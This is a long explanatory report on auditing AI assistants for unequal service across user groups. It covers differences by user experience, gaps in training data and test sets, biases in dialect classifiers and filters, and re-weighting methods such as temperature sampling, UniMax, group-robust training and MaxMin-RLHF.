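Experienced users may get better results because they ask for different things, phrase requests better, or are better at judging answers and following them up. An auditor needs to separate these causes because the developer can address only some of them by changing the model.

Anthropic's comparison of longer-term and newer Claude users separates the first cause from the other two. Before any adjustment, longer-term users had an advantage of about 5 percentage points in successful conversations. Among people doing the same narrowly defined task, the advantage was about 3 points, so the choice of task seems to explain roughly 2 of the 5. After full adjustment, the advantage was about 4 points.

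The tasks differed considerably. Revising manuscripts and raising money for a start-up were typical of long-standing users, while newer users were more likely to ask for haikus and sports scores. Experienced users also refined results over several messages more often and handed over whole tasks less often. This could mean that people learn to use Claude better, but Anthropic compared different people at one time, and those who signed up early may have been more skilled from the start. Following the same users for a year would help settle the question.

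The study of Chinese speakers' requests shows that phrasing can matter, though it didn't test experience. The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps people judge a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 199 people answered six questions each with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. People who used chatbots more often knew more about them (a correlation of 0.41) but also trusted them more (0.33). They might therefore be better at spotting wrong answers but less likely to look for them. These correlations don't show which effect is stronger, and the researchers left frequency of use out of their models of accuracy.

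An experiment could measure all three causes. The auditor would first give newcomers and experienced users the same tasks, which removes differences in what they ask, and grade the assistant's first answers to see the effect of phrasing. The auditor would then give both groups identical answers, some of them wrong, to see who notices the errors and asks a useful follow-up question.

### Trials with lay users

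*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 318 university students took a short course in Python or game theory. Two-thirds could use a GPT model while studying and doing an assignment, and the others could not use any language model. Everyone then took an exam without a language model.

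Students who copied the model's answers did little or no better on the exam than those without access to the model. Students who tried the problems first, questioned the answers or corrected mistakes tended to score higher. These habits were more common among students with more prior knowledge and, most clearly in game theory, among those from higher-ranked universities.

The title overstates the role of these habits. They accounted for only 14% to 19% of the link between background and exam scores in game theory, and 31% to 32% in Python. The trial also assigned access at random but not study habits, and students who corrected the model's errors may already have known more. When Yi and colleagues compared how much students from different backgrounds gained from access, stronger students gained more in every comparison, but none of the differences was significant. The trial therefore doesn't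 establish that access widened the gap. Its exam also measured what students had learned, not the quality of the answers they received.

Other studies show that interacting with an assistant affects how well lay users do, but not which groups it serves worse. In MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, 67 people judged news headlines over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news when a chatbot helped them, a figure that covers all participants together.

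In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), people had to find an embassy on a map. Those who used a friendly chatbot succeeded more often than those who used a blunt one, though both chatbots gave the same route. People who had plain written directions and no chatbot did best. The chatbots could reveal the route only step by step and could not name the building, so ordinary assistants might do better. The researchers found no significant evidence that the effect of the chatbot's style differed between women and men. An audit that compared only chatbot users would have missed that written directions worked better.

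<!-- Editor's note, not for print: the Oxford medical-advice trial (S7) is left out. The research tool refused its preprint as "not to be used", and the journal version reports the same study. If the bar covers only the preprint, the trial belongs under "Trials with lay users". -->

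## Auditing the diversity of training data

An assistant may give some users worse answers because its training data contain too little text by people like them. Auditors can check for a shortage by counting how much of this text the data contain, but they need experiments to find out whether the shortage causes the worse answers.

An assistant learns from several kinds of data, and its developers rely on test sets to find problems. Auditors can usually count only some of what matters in each of these datasets.

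| Data | Usually countable | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Language, website, broad topic | The writer's country, dialect, race and education |
| Example answers | Language, type of task, spelling conventions | Who wrote them, and whether a model did |
| Preference data | Language, number of comparisons | Which rater made which choice |
| Raters | How many there were, sometimes their country, age and gender | Dialect, education |
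| Test sets | Language, type of task | The country whose people or customs the questions concern |

Developers often keep their training data secret. OpenAI and Meta, for example, did not release the pre-training text for GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most published audits therefore examine open datasets, some of which imitate commercial ones, and their findings may not apply to the leading assistants.

### Measures of diversity

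The representation ratio compares a group's share of the data with its share of the users:

representation ratio = share of the data / share of the users

Suppose a corpus (a collection of text) is 90% in one language and 5% in each of two others, while 60% of users write in the first language and 20% in each of the others. Dividing each language's share of the data by its share of the users gives ratios of 1.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two shares are equal.

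Two other measures describe the whole mix in one number. With p as each group's share, Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

The Shannon entropy of the groups' shares of the data is 0 if all the data belong to one group, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, if n groups have equal shares. For shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39, compared with a maximum of 1.10.

The effective number of groups is easier to interpret:

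1 / Σp² = 1 / (0.90² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 1 / 0.815 ≈ 1.23

The corpus contains three languages but is about as concentrated as one with 1.23 equally common languages. Real datasets can be similarly lopsided. The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes post-training data that over 13,000 volunteers wrote in 35 languages. Half of it is in English, 20% in German and 10% in Spanish. The effective number of languages is only a little over 3, no matter how the other 32 divide the remaining 20%.

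Entropy and the effective number would stay the same if two languages swapped shares, so neither shows which group is short of data. The representation ratio does show this, but it depends on whom the auditor counts as users. If an assistant works badly in Yoruba, few Yoruba speakers will use it, and Yoruba's tiny share of the training data will look proportionate. Auditors can avoid this problem by comparing the data with the population the product is meant to serve.

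A language's measured share of the training data also depends on the unit of counting. A tokeniser that splits Tamil into several times as many tokens as English will inflate Tamil's share if the audit counts tokens.

### Where web text comes from

Large web corpora are usually sorted by language, which doesn't separate Egyptian from Moroccan Arabic. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to label the documents in two open corpora, 30.9 billion in total, by region. They inferred the region from clues in the web address, such as a country-code ending, and could assign one to only 25.6% of documents. The amount of text varied more than a hundredfold between regions.

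These labels are weak evidence of where a writer lives. In a sample of web addresses whose labels had the highest confidence rating, the label matched the region declared in the page's code 41% of the time and the server's location 22% of the time. None of the three reliably indicates where the author lives, so a mismatch doesn't show which is wrong.

A region may have many documents but few sources. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 5,954 combinations of language and region and found that a single website supplied more than half the documents in 34% of them. In 83 combinations, one website supplied all the documents, and it was typically a multilingual portal or a "content farm" of machine-translated pages. An auditor who counted only documents would treat this text as representing the region, though people there may never have written or read it.

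A small sample can make a region seem underrepresented when it isn't. An earlier version of one analysis used a reduced sample of the English text, and the Caribbean appeared to have too little text on every cultural topic. The shortage disappeared in the full corpus, which had about 50 times as much English.

Auditors can also detect regional skew from spelling and vocabulary. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six pre-training corpora. American forms were more common in all six. They made up 73% of the spelling variants and 61% of the vocabulary variants in Wikipedia, and 87% and 75% in a corpus of books. This method doesn't require knowing who wrote the text, but British spelling is also standard in India, Nigeria and Australia, so it can't show how much text comes from each country.

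### Text about a group and text by it

A dataset can represent a country even if no one from that country helped make it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), a paper by a group that traces the origins of AI datasets, reported that datasets in languages of the Global South almost always drew their text from North American or European creators and websites, though the group warned that this was hard to measure precisely.

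*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024) audited nearly 4,000 public datasets from 1990 to 2024, in 608 languages and from 67 countries. It found that the number of languages and countries had risen, but that the data was not spread significantly more evenly among them than in 2013. A few new datasets in a rare language raise the number of languages, but they barely change each language's share of the data if English datasets multiply at the same time.

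Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026), in *AtlasNLP*, separated the country a dataset represents from the country where its creators work. They used language models to extract both from the papers that introduced 13,462 datasets, and checked samples by hand. Only 18.2% of the datasets had clear evidence of which country they represented. Five countries (the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany) accounted for 36.4% of the links between datasets and countries, while 39 of 197 countries had none. Among the 62 countries with enough data to compare, 39 were represented mostly by datasets that institutions elsewhere produced.

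A dataset produced abroad isn't necessarily bad, since a university in Michigan can hire speakers in Ethiopia. A country with a count of zero may still have datasets, because the audit covers only one archive of research papers and many papers don't state a country. English datasets were especially likely to lack a stated country, perhaps because their creators saw no need to specify whose English they had collected.

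### Why automatic labels fail for rare dialects

Nobody can read billions of documents, so auditors rely on classifiers to identify dialects. Even a fairly accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the documents it assigns to a rare dialect. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents are in a dialect, and a classifier recognises 90% of them but also mislabels 0.5% of the rest as that dialect. It assigns 5,895 documents to the dialect, but only 900 of them, about 15%, belong there. The audit therefore overstates the dialect's share nearly sixfold.

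*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined how often African American Language appears in 12 open corpora. A classifier identified the dialect in 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, 0.18% in RedPajama's lightly filtered successor, and 0.07% in C4, a widely used web corpus. Even if only 1% of an assistant's users wrote in the dialect, C4's representation ratio would be 0.07.

Three native speakers then read a sample of the texts from C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier had given a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it had given at least 90%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The classifier had been trained on tweets, and it seems to have misclassified words associated with Black culture as dialect. It must also have missed some real examples, so the true share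 could be higher or lower than 0.07%, though it is probably still tiny.

In the filtered version of C4, the readers thought that 51% of the texts that did contain dialect features were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and that most of these were not written by a person. Others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. About 12% of the documents that the classifier had found in this version shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics, which are authentic but unlike the way someone would ask an assistant about a tax form. Adding more text of these kinds would raise the dialect's share of the training data but do little to train a model on ordinary requests.

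### What filters remove

Developers filter web text to remove pornography, abuse and gibberish. C4's developers deleted every page containing a word from a block list. Deas and colleagues compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. According to their figures, the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier labelled as African American Language. Among grammatical features, sentences without the verb "to be", the construction that confused Amazon's Rufus, ranked first before filtering but much lower afterwards.

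Newer filters use models to score each document. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them, including language, toxicity and quality filters, on equal numbers of texts that a classifier had labelled as African American Language and as mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language texts than the mainstream English ones. This result agrees with the earlier research on minority text that Harvey and colleagues cite.

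The test probably overstates the harm to genuine dialect writing. It used texts that the classifier had given a dialect probability of at least 80%, but fewer than a third of such texts in C4 contained the dialect. Some filters may have correctly rejected lists of search terms. A stricter test would use texts that speakers of the dialect had confirmed.

Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on more reliable material, though without a mainstream comparison. Most filters favoured transcripts of real conversations over tweets and lyrics. But few such transcripts are available online, so a developer who relaxed the filters would mainly gain tweets and lyrics. The researchers suggest the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

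### Example answers and preference data

The American skew also appears in post-training data. Nayeem and Rafiei examined 21 public post-training datasets with 11.6 million samples, and American forms predominated in every one, with shares from 65% to 90%. The share was 76% overall and 81% in the datasets for preferences, reward models and safety.

The people who rate answers matter as well as the text. According to the 2026 review, many preference judgements come from a very small pool of raters, sometimes employees of the developer. Newer datasets are meant to broaden the pool. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 English speakers from a range of countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. These raters held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored the answers. Each score is linked to a profile of the rater, so an auditor can check whether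 groups prefer different answers.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compared it with PRISM and with HH, an older dataset from Anthropic. The averages in the table follow from the paper's totals.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
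|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Average comparisons per rater | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Choices traceable to a rater | No | Yes | Yes |

HH has six times as many comparisons as PRISM but reflects the preferences of far fewer people. An auditor who counted only comparisons would wrongly rank HH above PRISM for diversity of raters.

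Diverse raters can't express diverse preferences if all the answers they see are alike. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences between answers with traditional and secular values varied widely. When 21 language models answered the same everyday requests, nearly all their English answers leaned secular. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

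The researchers then trained models on PRISM's requests with different sets of answers. To keep the preferences constant, they had GPT-4o pick the answer closest to a given set of values. With PRISM's original answers, training barely moved the models towards those values. With deliberately varied answers, the trained models beat the starting models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

The experiment concerned values, not accuracy or completeness, but the same limit could affect quality. If all four explanations of a mortgage are equally technical, a rater who would prefer a plain one cannot show it. An audit of preference data therefore has to examine how varied both the answers and the raters are.

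*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested whether a model can rate answers as a member of a particular group would, which some developers might hope would save money. On three English rating tasks, telling the model which group to represent moved its ratings closer to those of the groups it already matched well and further from those of the others. The paper concludes that such prompts cannot replace recruiting people from those groups.

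### Gaps in the test sets

A shortage of test questions can hide a disparity even when the training data are adequate. Nwatu and colleagues sorted datasets into 30 task types, such as translation and question answering. For 79% of possible country-task pairs, they found no dataset with clear evidence that it represented that country.

Al Ghussin and colleagues compared web text with 277 test sets about culture. They divided the world into large regions and culture into 14 categories, such as values and social relationships. Every combination of region and category had some web text, but 56 of the 266 had no test set. The Caribbean lacked tests in 11 categories and Central America in 10. British English had 1.33 billion documents, more than any other combination of language and region, but no tests in 8 categories.

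The gaps by region are more trustworthy than the gaps by category, because the categories are rough. When two people sorted 100 topics from the corpus, they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance, and the automatic labels matched their agreed answers 22% of the time.

### Does more data bring better answers?

Groups with more data usually get better answers, but this correlation doesn't prove that the data are the cause. Nayeem and Rafiei found that models could predict American forms more easily than British ones, and usually wrote American English unless told otherwise. This is consistent with models copying their data, but American English dominated all the data they examined, so they could not check whether a model trained mostly on British text would favor British English.

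Experiments that change the data give stronger evidence. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 30 languages with different proportions of English. In one set of runs, they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, so adding English meant removing other text. Prediction error in the other languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40%, then rose.

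In another set of runs, the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of non-English text and added English on top. The models performed no worse in the other languages, even when English made up 60% of the total. A low share is therefore harmful mainly when it means too little text. An auditor can't tell this from the representation ratio alone, so should also report the amount of text.

Text in other languages also helps. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, used 774 training runs to build a formula for predicting a model's error in a language. It combines the size of the model with an "effective" amount of data:

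effective data = own text + Σ (weight × text in each related language) + weight × all other text

The weights reflect how much each source helps, and "related" means the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target in training. When tested on language mixes it had not been fitted to, the formula explained 64% of the variation in error using only the target language's own text and 82% using all three terms. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and languages that shared a script tended to help each other more. Two languages with equal shares of the data can therefore get quite different results.

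The same formula shows why repeating a small corpus soon stops helping. If a language has U tokens of distinct text and the model trains on D tokens by going over it repeatedly, the text is worth

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ determines how fast repetition loses its value. As an invented example, take a billion distinct tokens and a λ of 0.5. Ten passes are worth about 3 billion tokens of new text, and no number of further passes would be worth more. Longpre and colleagues saw such diminishing returns for Hindi and Swahili. In their corpus, each had less than 0.3% as much text as English.

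Giving rare languages extra weight can do harm if their text is poor. Foroutan and colleagues expanded their training data from 25 languages to 400 while keeping the total amount of text fixed. When each language kept its natural share, the languages already included did about as well as before. When the researchers gave the rare languages more weight, prediction error in the others rose by up to about 0.1. This was partly because the others lost text, but error still rose, by less, when they kept the same amount. Foroutan and colleagues blame noisy web pages in the rare languages and recommend collecting and cleaning text in those languages before rebalancing it.

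These experiments are limited evidence about assistants. Foroutan's models had at most 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and Longpre's at most 8 billion, far fewer than the largest models. Both teams mostly measured prediction error, and neither studied post-training. They also varied languages, not dialects or social groups. Raman and colleagues argue that researchers still poorly understand how training data affect a model's fairness in use, and that curating a dataset cannot guarantee that fairness.

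Adding training text may also do little to close a gap that the training data didn't cause. If the assistants' Spanish answers about voting were less complete because the models searched the web less often, a developer could double the Spanish training text and the answers could still omit the deadline voters need.

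## Re-weighting the data and the training objective

A developer who can't collect more text or ratings from an underserved group can give the existing material more weight in training. This is cheaper than collecting new data, but it adds no information, and most versions help only groups that the developer has already identified.

### Inverse-frequency weights

Suppose a developer has 1,000 example answers, 950 to requests in standard English and 50 to requests in a dialect. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of the model's error, over all 1,000 examples, so the dialect has little influence on the result. An importance weight multiplies the loss on an example to change its influence. Inverse-frequency weights give every group the same total:

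weight = all examples / (number of groups × examples in the group)

Each standard English example gets a weight of 1,000 / (2 × 950) ≈ 0.526, and each dialect example gets 1,000 / (2 × 50) = 10. The weights in each group add up to 500.

Half of the total weight now rests on 50 examples, so a mistake in one of them counts 19 times as much as a mistake in a standard English example. The effective sample size expresses this cost. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average as precisely as the weighted ones do:

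(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (950 × 0.526² + 50 × 10²) ≈ 190

The weighted average of all 1,000 examples therefore varies by chance about as much as an ordinary average of 190 examples. For a neural network, this is only a rough guide, because what the model learns from one group can help it with the other.

### Temperature sampling

Languages differ in size far more than these two groups. In one large web corpus, English has over 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba, according to Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*. Developers therefore seldom give all languages equal shares. Most use temperature sampling, which changes how often training draws on each language. If p is a language's natural share of the text, its new share is

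p^α / Σ p^α

An α of 1 keeps the natural shares, and an α of 0 makes all shares equal. Some papers give the temperature τ = 1/α instead. With two languages and α = 0.3, a language with 5% of the text gets a share of 0.05^0.3 / (0.05^0.3 + 0.95^0.3) = 0.407 / (0.407 + 0.985), or about 29%.

The table shows other values of α for the same two languages, for a model that trains on as many tokens as the whole corpus contains. A larger share for the small language therefore means training on its text more than once.

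| α | Share of the 5% language | Passes over its text | Effective size of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 11% | 2.3 | 923 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 3.7 | 718 |
| 0.3 | 29% | 5.9 | 447 |
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 190 |

The value 0.3 became popular through XLM-R, a 100-language model described in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). In their tests, a higher α improved results in English and French, a lower one improved results in Swahili and Urdu, and 0.3 worked best overall. Researchers still use 0.3, as in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), where English gets 19.4% of the training text in a 12-language model and 5.7% in a 200-language one.

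### What repeating scarce text does

Repeating training data a few times does little harm. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a model trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Further passes brought meaningful gains up to about the sixteenth.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that the tolerable number of passes depends on the model's size. The second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. But when models of different sizes trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. Scarce languages are in a similar position, because the amount of text stays the same while developers build larger models. The comparison is imperfect, because the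 models in the study repeated all their training data, whereas a multilingual model repeats only the text in its scarce languages.

Temperature sampling doesn't limit how often a language's data is repeated. Chung and colleagues calculated that with α = 0.3 and a trillion training tokens, a model would see the data for the smallest languages more than 100 times. They trained models of three sizes and checked whether each overfitted on Yoruba, meaning that it memorised the training text and got worse at predicting new text. The smallest model did not overfit, the middle one overfitted slightly, and the largest did so clearly. A developer who chose α using small models would have missed the problem. Chung and colleagues also cite research in which repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times did as much harm as halving the model's size, so the harm may spread to other languages.

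Their remedy, UniMax, caps the number of passes over each language's data. Starting with the smallest language, it gives each an equal share of the training budget, up to the cap, and splits any unused share among the larger languages. Suppose three languages have 1,000, 100 and 5 billion tokens, the budget is 300 billion, and the cap is four passes. An equal share would be 100 billion, but the smallest language is capped at 20 billion, so the other two get 140 billion each. Temperature sampling at α = 0.3 would give the smallest about 36 billion, or seven passes. In the team's experiments, UniMax did better than temperature sampling at every model size.

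*mmBERT* (2025) describes a multilingual model for analysing text. To limit repetition, its developers lowered α from 0.7 to 0.3 during training and added the scarcer languages late. But this timing may not improve the final result by itself. When Foroutan and colleagues introduced languages in stages, the average loss outside English was about the same as when they trained on all the languages from the start.

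Small trial runs can also mislead developers about the right mixture, as *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) explains. If a corpus of a billion tokens makes up 10% of a 10-billion-token trial, the model trains on it once. In a full run of a trillion tokens, the same 10% share means 100 passes through the corpus. The paper proposes shrinking the corpora in the trial until the number of passes matches the full run.

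### Competition between languages

The languages share the same parameters, so improving a model's performance in one can worsen it in others. Conneau and colleagues found that accuracy on a test of sentence meaning fell from 71.8% to 67.7% when they increased the number of languages from 7 to 100 without enlarging the model. A larger model trained on 30 languages did as well as the 7-language model.

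Longpre and colleagues estimated what it takes to avoid this loss. To serve four times as many languages equally well, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which together take about 3.8 times the computing power. Each language needs 32% less text because training on one language improves performance in related ones. But the estimate doesn't account for repeating the same text during training, so it is too low for languages that run out of text.

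Some developers decide against giving scarce languages more weight. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compared α = 0.7 with α = 0.3 for a small model. The lower value, which gives scarce languages more weight, reduced perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 3.55 to 3.22 in the low-resource language but raised it from 7.47 to 8.42 in one of the high-resource ones. The developers cared more about the high-resource languages, so they did not give the scarce ones more weight. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a speech recogniser for over 1,600 languages, intended above all to serve the scarce ones. For those languages, natural shares were by far the worst of the settings tried, and equal shares were the best. The two teams worked on different tasks, but their choice of α also depended on whom they meant to serve.

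Re-weighting can even lower performance in a language whose own share doesn't change. Foroutan and colleagues kept English at 40% of the training text and varied the shares of 25 other languages. English benchmark scores averaged 50.1% with natural shares and 43.2% with temperature sampling. They suggest that English benefited less from related languages such as German and French. But the two models had almost identical loss on English text, so that explanation is uncertain.

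### Training for the worst-served group

Inverse-frequency weights depend only on a group's size, though a small group may be easy to serve and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group-robust training, bases the weights on the model's errors instead. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise the largest group loss:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm for this:

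1. Give every group the same weight q.
2. Measure the model's loss L on a sample from a group.
3. Multiply that group's weight by e^(ηL), where η sets the speed of adjustment, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
4. Update the model, multiplying the size of the step by the group's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.4 and 1.2. If η is 0.5, one round for each group moves the weights to about 0.40 and 0.60, and a second moves them to 0.31 and 0.69 if the losses stay the same. The worse-served group keeps gaining weight until its loss falls to the other group's level. Making answers worse for the better-served group doesn't improve the objective, but the method doesn't prevent it.

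Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on two image tasks and on MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the MultiNLI training data, contradictions often contain words such as "never" or "nobody". A model can learn to rely on these words and fail on contradictions that lack them. The researchers therefore grouped the examples by correct answer and by whether they contained a negative word. The table gives accuracy for the worst group, with the overall average in brackets.

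| Task | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird in a photograph | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour in a photograph | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Group-robust training lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points and added less than 5% to computing time. Equal weights failed on the language task, apparently because the model fit the rarest group at the expense of the others. The models tested are very old and only sort inputs into categories, so the figures show how the method behaves but don't measure how much it would help an assistant's users.

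### Why a large model can ignore the weights

The gains in the table depend on preventing the model from fitting its training data perfectly. A large network can often get every training example right, with a loss close to zero. If the loss reaches zero, the weighted total is 0.526 × 0 + 10 × 0 = 0, whatever the weights. Group-robust training then has no loss left to reduce, because the worst group's training loss is also zero. The model can still do badly on new examples from that group, because it may have memorised the group's few training examples without learning a general rule.

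Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed in a range of networks that weights had a clear effect early in training, which then faded. After enough training, most weight ratios between 1:256 and 256:1 gave results they could not distinguish from unweighted training. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a mathematical account of this fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

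One solution is early stopping, which ends training before the model has memorised all the training data. Another is regularisation, usually a penalty on large parameter values that discourages a perfect fit. Either way, the model still makes some training errors, and the weights on the data influence which groups those errors affect. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy after full training was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with group-robust training. With early stopping, the figures were 66.0% and 77.7% respectively.

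Regularisation can lower worst-group accuracy when training ignores groups. In the bird task, a strong penalty reduced it from 60.0% to 21.3% under ordinary training, because the model kept its average accuracy high by sacrificing accuracy on the rare group. With group-robust training and the same penalty, worst-group accuracy reached 84.6%. The right strength also varies, and stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI. Byrd and Lipton point out that the effect of a weight depends on how strongly the developer regularises, so a weight of 10 doesn't reliably give an example ten times the influence.

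This problem is probably smaller in pre-training, because nobody can predict every next word of ordinary text and the loss never gets near zero. It is more likely in post-training, when a developer may train the model on the same few thousand example answers several times.

### One reward model for people who disagree

Reinforcement learning at OpenAI reduced stereotyping without weighting groups. But the reward models used in such training can favour the majority's preferences when groups of raters want different answers.

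Suppose 80% of raters choose a detailed explanation over a plain one 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose it only 20% of the time. Over all raters, the detailed one wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of comparisons. Reward models usually turn such preferences into scores r with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reward model fitted to the majority's choices scores the detailed explanation 2.2 higher than the plain one, while a model fitted to the minority's choices scores the plain one 1.4 higher. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices scores the detailed explanation 1.15 higher, so the assistant learns to give it to all users.

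Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward model must fit some groups badly. For a group that makes up a share η of the raters, the distance between the shared reward model's parameters and the group's own is at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and D limits the size of the numbers that describe an answer. The guaranteed mismatch is therefore larger for small and unusual groups. The authors call this an impossibility result, but it assumes a simple kind of reward model that doesn't know who is asking.

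They also had GPT-4 simulate users according to written preferences, then trained reward models on those users' choices. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with users from each group.

| Majority to minority | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Below 50%, the reward model scores the answer that the minority rejects higher in more than half of comparisons. A ratio of 2:1 was enough to cause this.

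### MaxMin-RLHF

The method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose uses a separate reward model for each group and doesn't need to know in advance who belongs where:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Score the assistant's answers with every reward model and find the group with the lowest average score.
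4. Update the assistant to raise that group's score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and return to step 3.

In their main test, the first two steps sorted all the simulated users correctly within four rounds. The researchers then trained Tulu 2 7B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the untrained version's on 50 requests. By the minority's standards, the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 60.0%, 56.0% and 55.6% of comparisons in three datasets. The model trained with a single reward model, based on a 10:1 mix, won 45.1%, 46.0% and 45.0%. The majority's win rates were also slightly higher with MaxMin-RLHF.

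This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because its reward models appear to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. A single reward model trained on a 1:1 mix had minority win rates of 52.0%, 54.0% and 52.6%, so the method's gains over it are 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. With only 50 requests, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The simulated users also had much tidier preferences than real people do.

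*MPO* (2025) criticises MaxMin-RLHF for unstable training and for the resources that several reward models require. Another problem is that scores from different groups' reward models may not be comparable. Preferences determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would change none of its predictions, but it could change which group has the lowest average. The developer therefore has to put the reward models on a common scale for step 3 to be meaningful.

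### Robust training without a reward model

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) avoid separate reward models by building on direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant itself to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. Their version minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss, using nearly the same algorithm as Sagawa and colleagues.

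In a simulation with two groups of equal size but different preferences, inverse-frequency weights had no effect because the groups were already balanced, but the group-robust method reduced the higher of the two groups' errors. The researchers then trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred answer was the most popular one in that country, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. Group-robust training produced a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than ordinary training did, and smaller differences between countries.

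The prompts included the user's country, so the assistant has to know the user's group during use as well as in training, while Sagawa's method needs group labels only in training. Matching the most popular answer in a country is also a doubtful form of fairness, because a Nigerian who disagrees with most other Nigerians gets an answer that reflects the majority's view. Ramesh and colleagues add that focusing on the worst-performing group can lower average performance. They suggest a setting that balances the two but leave open how to choose it.

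### Newer methods and unlisted groups

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) addresses differences in scale between groups' scores. Its method compares an answer's score with the past average for the same preference group, adjusted for how much that group's scores vary. If one group's scores average 0.3 and another's 0.8, an answer that scores 0.45 for the first group counts as good, and one that scores 0.75 for the second counts as slightly poor. The method requires a preference or cluster label for every user in training, but many preference datasets, such as Anthropic's older HH, have no information about individual raters.

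Members of a group also differ in ways that its label doesn't show. *TPO* (2026) therefore extends robust training to changes in what group members ask and which answers they prefer. This added protection can lower average quality because it involves preparing for unlikely worst cases.

Group-robust training adjusts only for the groups the developer lists. Like separate audits by gender and by age, a list of only women, men, younger users and older users can hide worse answers for older women and younger men. If the four listed groups have equal losses, the algorithm keeps their weights equal. Listing every combination of gender and age would solve this, but each weight would then be based on fewer examples.

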